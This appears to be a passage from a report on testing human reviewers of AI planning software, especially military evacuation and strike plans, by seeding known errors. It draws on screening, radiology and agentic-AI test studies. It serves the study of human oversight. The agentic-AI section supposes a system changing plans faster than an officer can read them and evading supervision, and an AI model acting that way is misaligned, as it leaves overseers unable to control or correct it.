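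Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million X-ray images with fake threats inserted, inspected by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave scores reliable enough to compare groups. Scores that could affect someone's job needed more than 200 on average. If 3 percent of plans contained a seeded error, a reviewer who checked 108 plans per shift would meet about three. Reaching 100 would take a month of daily shifts, so it makes sense to score whole teams first.

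The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners with better scores on the projected images were more likely to find these items, so the scores measure a useful skill. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected images.

One reason may be that some projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images. Their ratings suggest that 34 percent of projected images have visible flaws or show something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Military testers could make the same mistake by typing a false record in a slightly different format from the real ones. Reviewers would then learn to spot the different format instead of gaps in the data.

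Repeating the same test images can also inflate scores. At the airport in Buser's study, the average catch rate rose to about 90 percent, but the data could not show whether screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images. The study recommends replacing the easiest images when scores get that high.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 breast X-rays to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1 percent of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the added X-rays. Six of them later read the same 100 X-rays in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent of the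 cancers.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But all six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent.

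A test in which half the plans are bad makes reviewers look better than they are at work, where errors are rarer. But a test with rare errors takes much longer. If 3 percent of the plans contain a seeded error, a test with 60 errors needs 2,000 plans. Checking them at nine plans per hour would take about 220 hours, so the staff would have to spread the test over several reviewers and weeks.

Seeding may itself improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added trials that contained a T and showed them where it was. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind that appeared more often in the added trials. Seeding only stale records might therefore do little to help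 reviewers notice a missing constraint.

Seeding, or inserting known cases, is better supported as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen everything.

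Errors can also suddenly become common, for example if a data feed stops and the software keeps planning from yesterday's records. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice such a failure. They gave 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, an AI tool that classified heart sounds. Its accuracy fell in steps from 90 percent to zero. The physicians' accuracy with the tool fell from 81 to 58 percent, and only six reported afterwards that they had noticed the decline.

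Half of the physicians had to judge each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer. Their first judgments stayed about as accurate throughout, but they often abandoned correct ones once they saw the AI's answer. In the last block, their final answers were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. This weakens the case for relying on a reviewer's own initial estimate as a safeguard. A staff should include at least one test in which a whole data feed fails. It should also measure how well reviewers plan without the software, because if they do worse with it, the check is not working.

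### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Seeded errors show how reviewers handle mistakes that the testers thought of. Real errors have no answer key, but two reviewers who check the same plans separately can provide an estimate of how well reviewers catch them. The method is the same as in the earlier comparison of two lists of assumptions.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 9, and 6 of them are the same. The first reviewer has found 6 of the second's 9, or two-thirds. If that reviewer finds two-thirds of all errors, the 12 must be two-thirds of the total:

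12 × 9 / 6 = 18

Together the two reviewers have found 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 different errors, so an estimated three remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had found only five of the same errors, the estimated total would be about 22, with five or six still to be found. Somebody also has to confirm that each finding is a real error, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises make the estimated total too high.

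The more serious problem is a shared blind spot. Suppose the plans contain ten more errors that come from an old database both reviewers trust. Neither reviewer finds them, so the counts remain 12, 9 and 6 and the estimate remains 18. The true total is now 28, so the reviewers have missed 13 errors instead of three.

Litvak's experiment shows why the two methods should be used together. All the AI systems missed the same seven omissions, and comparing their findings without an answer key could not have revealed them. For real plans, the staff can take a small random sample and have someone confirm every fact in it directly with the units. Any error found this way that both reviewers missed is evidence that they share a blind spot.

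### Software that changes after the test

A test result can also go out of date. Richard and colleagues studied this problem for agentic AI, which pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions and chooses its own sources and tools. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced such a system, Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational data continuously and present commanders with options.

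They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. From these practices they identified eight assumptions that testers make, sorted them into four groups, and argued that agentic systems weaken all eight. The evacuation examples here are illustrations.

| What testers assume | How it could fail in the evacuation |
|---|---|
| They can describe the system's inputs and behaviour in advance | The agent consults a weather service that was not in the test |
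| The system they tested is the one in use | It remembers from last week that the refuelling point was open |
| Parts that work separately also work together | The fuel and flight plans are each valid but assume different take-off times |
| A person can supervise it | It changes the plan faster than an officer can read it |

In the second row, nobody has changed the software, so the usual rule of retesting after an update would not apply. An officer taking over the next watch may also be unable to tell what the agent observed from what it inferred.

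The study concludes that testers cannot support a broad claim such as "this system plans safely", but may be able to support ten narrower ones. For example, they could show that an agent is reliable in one defined role, that its plans vary only within known limits from run to run, or that a separate program blocks forbidden actions. The study also recommends giving evidence an expiry date and making a named owner responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

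The largest gap the study found is in supervision, for which it proposes no test. Until criteria for supervision exist, according to the study, the promise of human oversight depends on an operator being present, not on evidence that the operator can do the job. Planting errors in plans to see whether operators catch them could supply some of that evidence. The study relies mostly on inference from public documents and did not test a fielded system, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

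### After a poor result

The staff should decide what counts as a failure before the test, because it is tempting to lower the standard afterwards. A single missed school in a set of strike plans might be enough to suspend the tool for strikes, while a missed fuel delay in a supply plan might not. What to change depends on the pattern of misses:

| Result | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
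| Reviewers miss more when plans arrive faster | Too little time | Fewer plans per reviewer |
| Everyone misses the same kind of gap | Their sources do not contain the fact | Different data, or direct contact with the units |
| Reviewers stop many good plans | They cannot measure the thing they are checking | An automatic comparison |
| The misses continue after these changes | The check cannot support this use | A narrower use of the tool |

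Workload limits already exist in aviation, where the European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session. Narrowing the software's use might mean letting it schedule supply runs but not choose targets.

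Changing the software may do more good than urging reviewers to be careful. After the failed margin checks, Court and colleagues discussed remedies with the physicists. They ranked default margins for each hospital first, followed by an alert whenever a user changes a default. Training and warnings in the manual came last. The researchers have not yet tested these remedies.

The evidence for checklists is somewhat better. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) planted errors in automatically generated radiotherapy plans. Eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one, though they used it in the second round, when they had more practice. Most of them thought 90 items were too many, so the researchers cut the list to 18. In a second study, trainees caught 53 percent of errors without the shorter list and 70 percent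 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nealon and colleagues also planned to make new users find every seeded error in a set of test plans before using the program for patients. Anyone who missed an error would get more training, and the team would add any missing item to the checklist. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that many airports have a similar rule under EU regulation. Screeners whose scores fall too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

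The staff should repeat the test after any change that could affect the result, such as a new model, data source, display or group of reviewers, or a faster tempo. The result should also expire on a fixed date, because the staff can't see every change. Litvak notes that AI companies update some models without changing their names. To detect gradual changes, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested and giving it a sample of live inputs from time to time. If its plans begin to differ from those of the system in use, the staff should retest. Each retest needs new errors, since reviewers will remember the old ones.

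### Keeping seeded errors out of live orders

Tests are safest when run on a separate copy of the planning system that has no connection to the units. Testers should never alter the live knowledge base, even briefly, because another headquarters could copy a false record before the testers restored the true one. The error would then spread, as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo did.

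The drawback of a separate exercise is that reviewers know it is a test. In the radiotherapy study, one physicist who had ignored margins began to flag them after learning that they were an issue. To measure ordinary vigilance, the staff may want to slip a few seeded plans into the live queue. Evans and colleagues did this safely with X-rays by giving each seeded image a fictitious patient name and number and blocking it from any official report. Radiologists learned that a case was seeded only when they tried to file an abnormal result.

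A military version needs at least two independent barriers to keep seeded plans from being carried out. Seeded plans could use call signs that look genuine to the reviewer but belong to no real unit, so that nobody could act on the orders. The program that sends orders should also check every plan against a hidden list of seeded ones and block any match. The testers should try both barriers before the first seeded plan enters the queue.

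A test controller on each shift keeps the list of seeded plans and tells reviewers the answer as soon as they have decided. The controller also withdraws all seeded plans when the queue grows long, so that a fake evacuation plan does not delay the review of a real one. Reviewers have to treat every suspected error as real until the controller confirms that it was planted. Otherwise, someone who notices that the refuelling point has gone silent may assume it is a test.
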